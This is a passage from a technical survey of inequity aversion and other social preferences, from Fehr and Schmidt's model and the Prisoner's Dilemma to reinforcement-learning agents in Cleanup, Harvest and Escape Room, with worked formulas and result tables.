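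The first sum adds up how far the better-off players are ahead of player $i$, and the second adds up how far the worse-off players are behind player $i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets the penalty for being behind (disadvantageous inequity, or loosely envy), and $\beta_i$ sets the penalty for being ahead (advantageous inequity, or guilt). Dividing by $n-1$ stops the penalties from growing just because the group is larger.

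For example, a player who has 6 while four others have 10, 8, 2 and 0 is behind by a total of $4+2=6$ and ahead by a total of $4+6=10$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.6$, its utility is $6 - 6/4 - 0.6\times10/4 = 3$. The gap between the player with 10 and the player with 0 does not affect its utility, because the model counts only inequality between the player itself and others.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta$ is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than $\alpha$. A player who is ahead of one other player and has $\beta=0.5$ is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other, since giving it costs a dollar but narrows the gap by two. With $\beta=1$, the player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead, which they considered implausible. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$. A player who is behind and has $\alpha=4$ would pay a dollar to reduce the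 other's payoff by 1.25. In the ultimatum game, a responder offered a share $s$ below one half gets a utility of $s-\alpha(1-2s)$ by accepting, so with $\alpha=1$ it rejects anything less than a third.

Later measurements support the general idea of inequity aversion better than its details. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average weight of 0.467 on being behind and 0.331 on being ahead, with large differences between studies and between people. Among the studies that estimated both weights, being behind mattered more than being ahead in only about 40% of cases, which casts doubt on the assumption that $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from the wider literature that a large majority of people have social preferences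 of some kind.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem of trust

With Axelrod's payoffs, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so neither outcome involves any inequality. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and is ahead by 5, which gives it a utility of $5-5\beta$. The cooperator gets 0 and is behind by 5, so its utility is $-5\alpha$. These are the utilities when both players have $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.6$:

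| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, since 3 is more than 2. In general this requires $3 > 5-5\beta$, or $\beta > 0.4$. Against a defector, cooperating gives $-5\alpha$ and defecting gives 1, so defection is better whatever the weights. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium. Two players with enough guilt each want to cooperate if the other does, so each has to decide whether to trust the other. Envy makes this harder because it lowers a player's reward for cooperating with a defector.

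Pure altruism has a different effect. In the main model of *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026), a player adds a fraction of the co-player's payoff to its own. With Axelrod's payoffs, a fraction above one quarter makes cooperating with a defector worthwhile, because the player loses 1 while the co-player gains 4. For an inequity-averse player, the same act turns an equal outcome into an unequal one.

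Hashidate also derives the condition for inequity-averse players in any Prisoner's Dilemma. As before, $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for exploiting a cooperator and $S$ for being exploited. A player that expects its co-player to cooperate with probability $q$ should cooperate if

$$q\,\beta - (1-q)\,\alpha \;\geq\; \frac{q\,(T-R) + (1-q)(P-S)}{T-S}$$

The left side is the guilt that cooperating would avoid, minus the envy it risks. The right side is the average material gain from defecting. Both are divided by $T-S$, the payoff gap between exploiter and exploited. If the co-player is certain to cooperate, the condition becomes $\beta \geq (T-R)/(T-S)$, and this threshold is 0.4 with Axelrod's payoffs. If the co-player is certain to defect, no player can satisfy the condition, because the left side is zero or negative and the right side is positive.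 According to a corollary in the same appendix, some players with guilt below the threshold are certain to cooperate. This must be an error, because defecting is better for them whatever the co-player does.

In Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis, the average weight on being ahead is 0.331, just below 0.4. The average person would therefore defect against a known cooperator in this game, though some people would not. To match results from ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a $\beta$ of 0, 30% have a $\beta$ of 0.25 and 40% have a $\beta$ of 0.6. Only the last group could cooperate here, and its members have an $\alpha$ of at least 1. The condition above requires them to expect cooperation from at least six in seven co-players. If they meet strangers at random, they can expect it from at most 40%, so nobody cooperates.

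People cooperate more than this model predicts. Hashidate cites a 2016 experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, in which $T=7$, $P=2$ and $S=1$. As they raised $R$ from 3 to 6, the cooperation rate in a single round rose from 23% to 60%. The model correctly predicts that cooperation rises, because the guilt threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.17, but it doesn't explain why so many people cooperated. Even with $R=6$, the most willing players in Fehr and Schmidt's population would need to expect 73% of the others to cooperate, and at most 70% of that population could ever do so. Either people overestimate how many others will cooperate, or they cooperate for reasons other than a dislike of inequality.

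### Beliefs and doubt

Hashidate's analysis focuses on players who do not know each other's weights and may hold different or mistaken beliefs about them. Cooperation then depends less on how fair-minded players are than on how fair-minded they think the others are. In an equilibrium with correct beliefs, the share of players who cooperate equals the share that everyone expects. With inequity aversion, universal defection is always such an equilibrium, because players who expect everyone else to defect will defect themselves.

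There may also be a better equilibrium. Hashidate gives an example with $R=1$, $P=0$, $S=-2$ and $T=2$, in which envy weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and guilt weights evenly between 0 and 3. The expected and actual shares of cooperators match at 0%, 39% and 86%. The middle value is unstable because slightly higher expectations lead to more cooperation than expected and push the group towards 86%, while slightly lower ones push it towards zero. So the same people with the same payoffs could end up mostly cooperating or not cooperating at all, depending on their initial expectations.

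However, the example depends on very strong guilt. Two thirds of its players have guilt weights above 1, which the model's assumptions exclude, and would throw away money just to reduce their lead over others. If guilt weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Mixed groups with realistic levels of guilt may therefore need something other than the expectation that others will cooperate in order to cooperate themselves.

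Doubt makes cooperation even more fragile. Hashidate considers a player that worries its best guess about the others is wrong, and so plans for a worse case. In this case, the others have less guilt and more envy than the player expects, which makes them more likely to defect. The less confident the player is, the further this case can be from its best guess. In the example, 58% of players would cooperate with someone who cooperated half the time. A player with enough doubt plans for a share below one half and, by the simplified rule used in this part of the analysis, stops cooperating, even though its best guess was favourable and correct.

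### Reward traces

Hughes and colleagues wanted to give these preferences to agents in games that last a thousand steps. The original formula compares final payoffs, but a learning agent receives its rewards one step at a time. Comparing rewards within a single step would make little sense, because two agents that ate apples on alternate steps would look unequal at every step. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent $j$ a reward trace, a running sum in which older rewards count less:

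$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is the agent's reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a second constant that makes old rewards fade faster. At each step, agent $i$ learns from its own reward minus two penalties:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i B_i^t - \beta_i A_i^t$$

Here $B_i^t$ measures how far the agent is behind the others, and $A_i^t$ how far it is ahead of them. Both are the averages from Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with traces in place of payoffs. The equation printed in 2018 has an error in the term for being ahead, which subtracts the other agent's trace from itself instead of from the agent's own. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) gives the correct form. The agents observe everyone's trace at every step, so they need access to one another's rewards.

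Suppose that Cleanup has just two agents and that $\gamma\lambda=0.9$. One agent eats an apple in each of the first two steps and nothing in the third, while the other cleans throughout. The best results in Hughes and colleagues' search over weights came with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$, which give these penalties:

| Step | Eater's reward | Eater's trace | Cleaner's trace | Eater's penalty if guilty | Cleaner's penalty if envious |
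|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.095 | 9.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.0855 | 8.55 |

The eater is still penalised in the third step, although it eats nothing. The guilt weight therefore has a much larger effect than its value suggests. A lead of one apple brings a penalty of $\beta$ at first, then $\beta\gamma\lambda$, and so on, for a total of $\beta/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ if later penalties are not discounted. With $\beta=0.05$, the total is 0.5 when $\gamma\lambda=0.9$ and 1 when $\gamma\lambda=0.95$. Above that, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses more from an apple than it gains, a case that Fehr and Schmidt excluded as implausible. This can happen to learning agents. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Cleanup, a strong penalty on being ahead made them stop eating.

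The envious cleaner's penalties are much larger than the value of an apple, so it has a strong incentive to use the fining beam. If it fines the eater in the fourth step, it loses 1 and the eater loses 50. Even if the eater then ate an apple at every step, it would take about 17 steps to catch up with the cleaner, and the cleaner would incur no envy penalty during that time.

These weights are very different from human ones. The traces strengthen envy and guilt equally, so the ratio of envy to guilt can be compared with the ratio in people. It is 100 to 1 in the agents that worked best and about 1.4 to 1 in the averages from Nunnari and Pozzi. Hughes and colleagues chose the weights for the results in training. The agents do broadly resemble people, and Hughes and colleagues found similar behaviour in small apple-sharing games modelled on economics experiments.

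### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested guilty and envious agents separately in five-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent learned independently with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) and saw only a 15-by-15 window of the map. Selfish agents trained in the same way did badly in both games.

When all five agents in Cleanup were penalised for earning more than others (guilt), two of them began cleaning the river steadily, the apples grew and the group earned a large collective return without any agent having to fine another. The penalty depends only on rewards, so it did not require the agents to take turns cleaning. The result depended on most of the group having the guilt penalty. Groups in which every agent was instead penalised for earning less than others (envy) cooperated no more than selfish groups.

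In Harvest, by contrast, five guilty agents did only slightly better than five selfish ones, while envious agents did much better. One envious agent among four selfish ones was enough to produce this improvement. The envious agent fined agents that picked too many apples, and the others learned to leave apples on the trees. The group then ate more apples and spread its picking over more of the episode.

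Each fine cancels out the group's reward from 51 apples, so the collective return rose much less than the number of apples eaten. Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as grossly inefficient, and note that people in laboratory experiments also waste a great deal on punishment. The success in Harvest is not easy to reproduce either. In Mohamed and colleagues' seven-agent version, agents with both penalties almost stopped harvesting or fined one another.

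### Penalties as an early warning

In both games, selfish behaviour is rewarded immediately but does its damage much later, so agents have trouble learning that the behaviour causes the damage. An inequity penalty arrives much sooner, and Hughes and colleagues call it an early warning system. A guilty agent is penalised as soon as it gets ahead. An envious agent is penalised while the other agent is still overpicking, so it can fine that agent soon after the offence.

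To test this explanation, they delayed the penalties. Guilty agents in Cleanup and envious agents in Harvest had the same preferences as before, but received the penalties some time after the inequality arose. The benefit disappeared in both games. If the penalties had worked only by making equal outcomes more attractive in the long run, a delay should have done less harm. The agents seem to have needed the penalty soon enough after an action to learn which action had caused it.

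The experiment provides less evidence about fairness itself. Reinforcement learning generally works worse with delayed rewards, so a delay would weaken almost any useful penalty. An immediate penalty for picking apples in sparse patches might have worked just as well in Harvest, though the designer would have to know in advance which behaviour was harmful. Inequity aversion doesn't require this knowledge, as long as the agents that do harm also earn more than the others.

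### Why each penalty fails in the other game

In Cleanup, a guilty agent that is ahead can narrow the gap by clearing waste, which makes apples grow for the others and keeps the agent at the river, where it isn't eating. Hughes and colleagues think that agents find this quickly by trial and error. Envy doesn't lead agents to clean in this way, because a fine makes standing in the field less attractive without making cleaning any more attractive than wandering about. Envy also penalises the wrong agents most, since those that clean have fewer apples than those that eat.

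Harvest requires agents to hold back. Guilt is a noisy signal of whether an agent is picking too much, because an agent's lead depends on which apples are nearby, and this changes quickly. If all five agents strip the orchard at the same speed, none is ahead and guilt has no effect. An agent can, however, be fined at the patch it is stripping. A fine may also deter an agent that is just learning to grab apples, since its early attempts are clumsy and gain it little.

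An appendix to the 2018 paper puts part of this argument into a simple model. The appendix swaps the two letters, using $\alpha$ for being ahead and $\beta$ for being behind, so the formulas here use $g$ for the weight on guilt. Take a large group in which a share $p$ of the agents cooperate. In the short run a cooperator gets $c$ and a defector gets a larger amount $d$. The group's average is $d-p(d-c)$, so a defector is ahead of it by $p(d-c)$. With guilt, the defector's utility becomes

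$$d - g\,p\,(d-c)$$

The cooperator is ahead of nobody and still gets $c$. Cooperating is therefore better when $gp > 1$, which requires a guilt weight above 1 and more than $1/g$ of the agents already cooperating. With $g=1.25$, for example, more than 80% have to cooperate for guilt to keep the rest from defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a weight of 0.4 was enough because a defector gained 2 but opened a gap of 5. In the short run of this model, a defector takes nothing from the others, so the gap is no larger than its gain. People's guilt weights are usually too low to meet this condition, but with reward traces a small weight can build up to more than 1.

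Envy has the opposite pattern. A cooperator is behind the average by $(1-p)(d-c)$, and this gap is what gives it a reason to fine others. Suppose that envy and fines together cost a cooperator $h_C$ times the gap and a defector $h_D$ times the gap. Cooperating is better when

$$(h_D - h_C)(1-p) > 1$$

This condition is easiest to satisfy when almost every agent defects. As more agents cooperate, the gap and the incentive to cooperate both shrink. If $h_D-h_C=2$, agents do better by cooperating until half the group cooperates, and better by defecting after that, so the group settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

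The argument about envy assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors, and Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might. In Harvest, an agent that avoids the enforcer also avoids the apples it would have overpicked. Enforcers also have reason not to fine one another, because an enforcer that is fined can retaliate.

The effect of guilt or envy therefore depends on what the agents learn first. According to Hughes and colleagues, several agents in Cleanup start by cooperating, which guilt requires. In Harvest, agents first learn to pick as much as they can, so an envious agent has plenty of defectors to fine. The model ignores all long-run effects, so it is too simple to predict how much cooperation a real game will produce. It does explain the difference in numbers, because guilt works only when many agents already cooperate, while enforcement is most effective when few do.

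### Exploiting a guilty agent

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", and give as evidence that cooperation in Cleanup required a whole group of them. Guilt penalises an agent only for earning more than others. If a selfish agent joins the group and spends every episode in the apple field, a guilty cleaner is not penalised for earning less and has no reason to stop cleaning or to fine the newcomer. Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agents would have stopped cooperating. If the guilty agents are still learning, they may also learn that their cleaning mostly provides apples for the newcomer, and cooperation can collapse.

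Fehr and Schmidt had already found a similar asymmetry in theory. Under some conditions, one selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if the others care strongly about equality. But when players can punish one another, a few who are averse to inequity can give a selfish majority a reason to contribute.

An envious agent with a fining beam is harder to exploit, but it protects itself by harming others. The designer also has to decide how many agents of each kind to put in a group, and the right mixture depends on the game. Hughes and colleagues treat this as another setting to tune. But the method avoids much of the work that approximate Markov tit-for-tat requires, because it doesn't need separately trained cooperative and selfish policies or a model of what the co-players will do. This is why they could use it with five agents, while the tit-for-tat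 experiments used only two.

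## Fairness when roles differ or others' rewards are hidden

Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents treat equal rewards as fair. This goes wrong when agents have different abilities or earn different amounts for the same work, because a gap in rewards may not reflect how anyone behaved. The agents also need to see one another's rewards, but rival manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to share their cars' objectives with each other.

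### Social value orientation

Inequity aversion is not the only social preference that relies on comparing rewards. Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents such a preference in the form of an angle. If agent $i$ has reward $r_i$ and the others have an average reward of $\bar r_{-i}$, the reward angle is

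$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it gets as much as the others' average, and 90° if only the others get any. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^*$ and learns from its own reward minus $w\,|\theta^* - \theta|$, where $w$ sets the strength of the preference. The rewards are smoothed over time, as in Hughes and colleagues' method.

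McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate patches, drawing five agents for each episode. Equality in this table runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Target angles in the population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
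| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists produced a lot of reward but shared it unequally. Each agent wanted the others to have the rewards, but some agents still had to collect them, and a few specialised in collecting while the rest worked. Populations with mixed targets largely avoided this split. Agents that aimed for equal shares achieved almost nothing in Cleanup. However, McKee and colleagues had chosen $w$ by testing only altruists, which may have disadvantaged the other populations.

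### Unequal rewards for equal conduct

A target of 45° has the same weakness as inequity aversion, because both treat a gap in rewards as a sign that somebody is not cooperating. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison. The column player has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence:

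| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Row player defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each player still saves a year by defecting, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But the column player is always behind, by five years if both cooperate and by two if it defects against a cooperator. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, these outcomes are worth $-6-5\alpha$ and $-5-2\alpha$ to it, so envy strengthens its reason to defect. The row player is always ahead, and a guilt weight above one third makes it cooperate whatever the column player does. Two inequity-averse players would therefore end up with the column player exploiting the row player, who would still appear better off, with three years in prison against five.

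Demir and colleagues correct this by placing each agent on its own scale before comparing it with others. If $e_i$ is the agent's reward trace, and $e_i^{\min}$ and $e_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, the normalised trace is

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

On the same kind of scale, both prisoners are at 0.67 if both cooperate and at 0.33 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector is at 1 and the cooperator at 0, so a gap now shows who defected. Normalising also helps social value orientation handle negative rewards. Without it, gaining 5 while others lose 5 gives the same angle, −45°, as losing 5 while others gain 5, although the first is selfish and the second self-sacrificing.

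They also gave each agent's social preference its own multiplier, so that a designer can hold agents with more influence over the game to a higher standard. Agents also no longer need to know everyone's rewards at every step. Each one reports its normalised trace to the agents that can see it, and passes on the latest figures it has for those out of sight.

The researchers tested the corrected methods in unequal versions of Coins and ten-agent Harvest, with ten training runs for each. In one version of Harvest, an apple was worth 1.5 to half of the agents and 0.5 to the others, and a hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps. Ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. With ordinary social value orientation, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward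 ones, which narrowed the reward gap. The corrected methods removed this incentive, and both types of agent harvested with less conflict. In Coins with unequal rewards, corrected inequity aversion led both players to collect only their own coins, while the ordinary version only partly did so. The corrected methods also did better when the agents differed in ability, for instance when half of them had a wider beam.

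Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They also set the multipliers by hand, at values from 1 to 13.5 depending on the game, method and type of agent. Because an agent's scale comes from its own history, an agent that others have always exploited has a low maximum and would seem well off whenever it came close to that maximum.

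The correction also involves a judgement about what is fair. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a constant leaves its normalised trace unchanged. Agents that get 0.5 per apple therefore count as equal to agents that get 1.5 when they eat the same number of apples at the same times, even though the second group earns three times as much. Demir and colleagues intend this, because they want to compare how cooperatively agents behave. This brings inequity aversion closer to reciprocity, in which agents also respond to each other's conduct.

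### Altruism and fairness over future returns

Unequal roles can also develop among identical agents, as they did among McKee and colleagues' altruists. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to prevent this by combining altruism, which gets the work done, with fairness, which spreads it. They wrote the paper for a 2022 conference and posted it online in July 2026. For two agents with returns $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$, the utility is

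$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how selfish the agent is, and $\rho$, which is at most 1, sets how much it dislikes inequality. With $\rho=1$ the utility is a weighted sum of the two returns, and as $\rho$ falls, the smaller return matters more. (The paper gives $\rho=0$ as the value at which inequality stops mattering, but in this formula that value is 1.) In Cleanup, the researchers used $\alpha=0.3$ and $\rho=0.2$. If both agents get 50, the utility is 50. If the co-player gets 100 and the agent gets nothing, the utility is 17, and if the agent gets 100 and the co-player gets nothing, it is 0.24.

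The returns in this formula count rewards from the current step onwards, whereas a reward trace is computed from past rewards. An agent that cleans the river therefore gets credit for the apples its co-player will eat as a result.

In a two-agent version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs with the new method and in two with inequity aversion. Pairs trained on their shared reward never did, because one agent always cleaned while the other ate. Pairs trained with the new method earned a combined 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.18 for the shared reward. With a reliable beam, the new method's advantage was smaller, with both agents learning to clean in six runs against three.

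Wei and colleagues also varied the altruism and fairness settings separately. More altruism led to more cleaning, while more fairness divided the cleaning more evenly without changing the total. With extreme altruism, the division became very unequal again. In Harvest, altruism stopped the agents from overpicking and fairness made little difference, though the comparison with other methods there used only one random seed. The agents rarely punished free riders and gave the co-player's return more than twice the weight of their own, so a selfish co-player could probably exploit them.

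### Nash welfare

With equal weights, Wei and colleagues' formula approaches the geometric mean of the returns as $\rho$ approaches zero. This is known as *Nash welfare*, and for $N$ agents it is

$$(R_1 \times R_2 \times \dots \times R_N)^{1/N}$$

Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' returns, is higher when the total is larger and when it is divided more evenly. Two agents with 100 each score 100, a division of 150 and 50 scores 87, and a division of 200 and 0 scores zero. Mohamed and colleagues use a version that adds 1 to each return before taking the mean and subtracts 1 at the end, so that 200 and 0 scores 13. They average each agent's return over many episodes before computing the score, so agents that take turns at a job that lowers their own return score higher than agents whose roles never change.

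Agents can also train on such a measure directly, but finding even an approximately optimal policy for expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022, *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*). Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply the welfare function to expected returns. In the version that corresponds to Nash welfare, a gain for an agent whose expected return is 100 counts about three times as much as the same gain for one whose expected return is 300. In Cleanup and Harvest, this produced higher total returns and a fairer division than training the same algorithms to maximize the total.

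Xu and colleagues also criticise methods based on reward traces, including inequity aversion and Demir and colleagues' correction of it. A trace makes the reward for an action depend on past events that the current state may not show, which violates an assumption behind the usual mathematical guarantees. Their own method avoids this by giving all agents one shared objective. Hughes and colleagues had rejected that approach because it assumes altruism.

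### Estimating others' rewards

All of these methods use the other agents' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues removed this requirement in October 2026 with what they call self-referenced social preferences. During training, each agent receives the observations and actions of the others but not their rewards. It learns a model $f_i$ that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to agent $j$:

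$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

The agent estimates what it would have earned in the other's place, which resembles the golden rule. Morri and colleagues' agents swapped perspectives in a similar way, but only with a single co-player. If all agents get the same reward for the same events, $\hat r_{ij}$ also estimates what agent $j$ actually earned. Each observation is centred on the agent that makes it, so eating an apple looks the same from every agent's position. The model also keeps training on up to 2,048 of the agent's own past rewarded steps, because an agent that only cleans would otherwise lose the ability to recognise an apple's value. The method hides rewards but little else, since each agent needs the others' observations during training.

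The estimates replace true rewards in the traces, which the agent uses in one of three social preferences. The first is inequity aversion. The second, which can be called benevolence, adds the others' average trace to the agent's own reward. The third is a version of social value orientation that adds the agent's own trace to the others' average, using weights set by the angle. At 45° the weights are equal and, unlike in McKee and colleagues' version, how the total is divided makes no difference.

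A trace covers only what an agent has already earned, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even if apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore tested an optional look-ahead term:

$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma\, V_i(o'_j)$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the estimated trace, and $V_i(o'_j)$ is the return that agent $i$ would expect from agent $j$'s new position. The fraction, which is 0.1 when $\gamma=0.99$ and $\gamma\lambda=0.9$, puts this value on the same scale as the trace. Suppose an eater has a trace of 2 and an expected return of 20, while a cleaner has a trace of 0 and an expected return of 30. The look-ahead reduces the gap between them from 2 to about 1.

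### Changing the reward or the policy update

One way to use the estimates is to add the social preference to the agent's reward, as Hughes and colleagues did with true rewards. The other way is to leave the reward alone and change how the agent updates its policy. PPO makes an action more likely according to its *advantage*, which is how much better things went afterwards than the agent expected. Mohamed and colleagues' agent calculates a similar score for each of the others, based on

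$$\hat r_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o'_j) - V_i(o_j)$$

It then adds a multiple of the others' average score to its own advantage. If an agent in Harvest strips a patch, the other agents' positions become less valuable, their scores turn negative, and the agent becomes less likely to strip a patch again.

Applying the preference in the policy update works well for benevolence but badly for inequity aversion. Being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores. This never penalizes the agent, so it has no reason to avoid being ahead. When inequity aversion is part of the reward, a lead reduces the agent's return.

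### Producing and sharing in Cleanup

Mohamed and colleagues tuned each method on three training runs, then trained the chosen settings from scratch on eight new random seeds. These are the average results for five agents in Cleanup, with settings chosen for collective return:

| Agents | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
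| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

In the most productive group in the table, the poorest agent got nothing, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. The self-referenced inequity-averse group collected about 12% less, but each agent got about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% in an equal split. The difference in output is uncertain because the 95% intervals, 1,530 ± 289 and 1,353 ± 93, overlap, but the difference in the poorest agent's share is far too large to be chance.

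Using estimates alone did not make the groups fairer. Benevolent agents with estimates in their reward and no look-ahead collected 1,512 apples and left the poorest agent with nothing.

More surprisingly, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that true rewards exaggerate how far an eater is ahead of a cleaner. But the look-ahead may explain much of the difference, because it doubled the output of the self-referenced agents, and the agents with true rewards didn't have it in this comparison. The result also varied with group size. With three agents, true rewards gave the higher output, 820 against 664. With seven, true rewards gave 345, while estimates gave 1,069 even without the look-ahead. The researchers have not isolated the cause.

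### Collapse in Harvest

In Harvest, with seven agents, true rewards gave both the highest collective return and the lowest:

| Agents | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 30 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 6 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, true rewards | 744 | 27 | 3 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 416 | 36 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | −1,935 | 0.2 | −771 |
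| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 271 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Control that ignores the others | 302 | 42 | 31 |

The inequity-averse agents with true rewards follow Hughes and colleagues' design, but with a different learning algorithm and larger groups. Only fines can make a collective return this negative. The 95% interval is ± 4,576, almost exactly what one run at about −15,500 and seven runs near zero would produce. This suggests the agents fined one another about 300 times per episode in a single run and hardly harvested in the others. The average therefore exaggerates how much they usually fought, but they failed both when they fought and when they didn't. Self-referenced agents avoided the fights because their chosen setting penalized being behind less.

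In the benevolent group with true rewards, one agent collected about 560 of the group's 657 points. The self-referenced benevolent group earned fewer points but shared them more evenly. Estimating rewards was hardest in this game, partly because the 50-point fine dominated what the model learned.

The control agents ignored the others and only rescaled their own reward, yet they had the highest Nash welfare. Selfish agents also scored well because their returns were equally low. High Nash welfare is therefore weak evidence of a social preference in this game, and Mohamed and colleagues report it alongside the total return and the poorest agent's return.

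### Taking turns at a costly job

Some jobs cannot be shared within an episode. In the game Escape Room, three of five agents have to pull a lever at the same time, each losing 1 reward, so that the other two can leave and receive 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever, while self-referenced inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead reached 17. Benevolent agents with estimates in the reward needed the look-ahead. Without it, they never reached the open door and so never learned that leaving brought a reward.

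In every successful group, however, the same three agents took the loss from pulling the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes and used it to reduce the agent's reward for gains if that agent had been ahead. Inequity-averse agents with estimates in their reward then shared the roles in all eight runs, and even the agent with the lowest return averaged 1.27 per episode. The total fell to 13.1 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of 0.35, so exactly three would do so by chance 18% of the time, which matched the observed rate.

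### Limited views and different values

In the experiments so far, Mohamed and colleagues' agents could see the whole map. When they saw only a 15-by-15 window, the self-referenced inequity-averse group that had shared Cleanup so well earned nothing. The reward estimates were still accurate, correlating at 0.98 or higher with the true rewards. The main problem was the look-ahead, which relies on an agent judging how good another agent's position is. A small window onto a different part of the map is often misleading, so an inequity-averse agent reacts to gaps that do not exist.

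Removing the look-ahead raised the group's return from zero to 111. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards earned 573 without the look-ahead but nothing when it was added. Benevolent agents with estimates in the policy update were much less affected and still earned about 1,280. With memory added to their networks, they earned 1,725 and had the highest Nash welfare of all the methods. In Harvest, the advantage in fairness disappeared when agents with memory trained for longer. A benevolent group with true rewards kept improving, and its poorest agent ended up better off than the poorest in any self-referenced group.

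Finally, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points instead of 1 for two of the five agents in Cleanup. A self-referenced agent cannot detect this, because it values an apple eaten by another agent as if it had eaten the apple itself. The two agents should have eaten more apples than the others to maximise the total return, or half as many to equalise returns. In every group, with true or estimated rewards, they ate about as many apples as the others and earned about twice as much.

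The poorest agents still did better in the self-referenced groups. With inequity aversion, they earned 224, compared with 117 when the agents knew the true rewards. But the experiment could not show whether judging others' rewards by one's own values does harm, because the agents that knew the true values did not act on them either. Their settings came from the game with equal values, where tuning had selected a weak penalty for being ahead. By Demir and colleagues' standard, the fair result would be an equal number of apples for each agent, whatever an apple is worth to the agent that eats it.

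## Agents that learn to match how well others treat them

Demir and colleagues moved inequity aversion closer to judging conduct, but their agents still compare rewards. Eccles and colleagues had already built agents in 2019 that compare conduct directly. Their experiments combine two kinds of agent, both trained with A3C, the algorithm that Hughes and colleagues used. An *innovator* maximises its own reward and nothing else. An *imitator* receives the game's reward plus an intrinsic reward for being as nice as the innovator:

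$$r_{\text{int}} = -\left(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\right)^2$$

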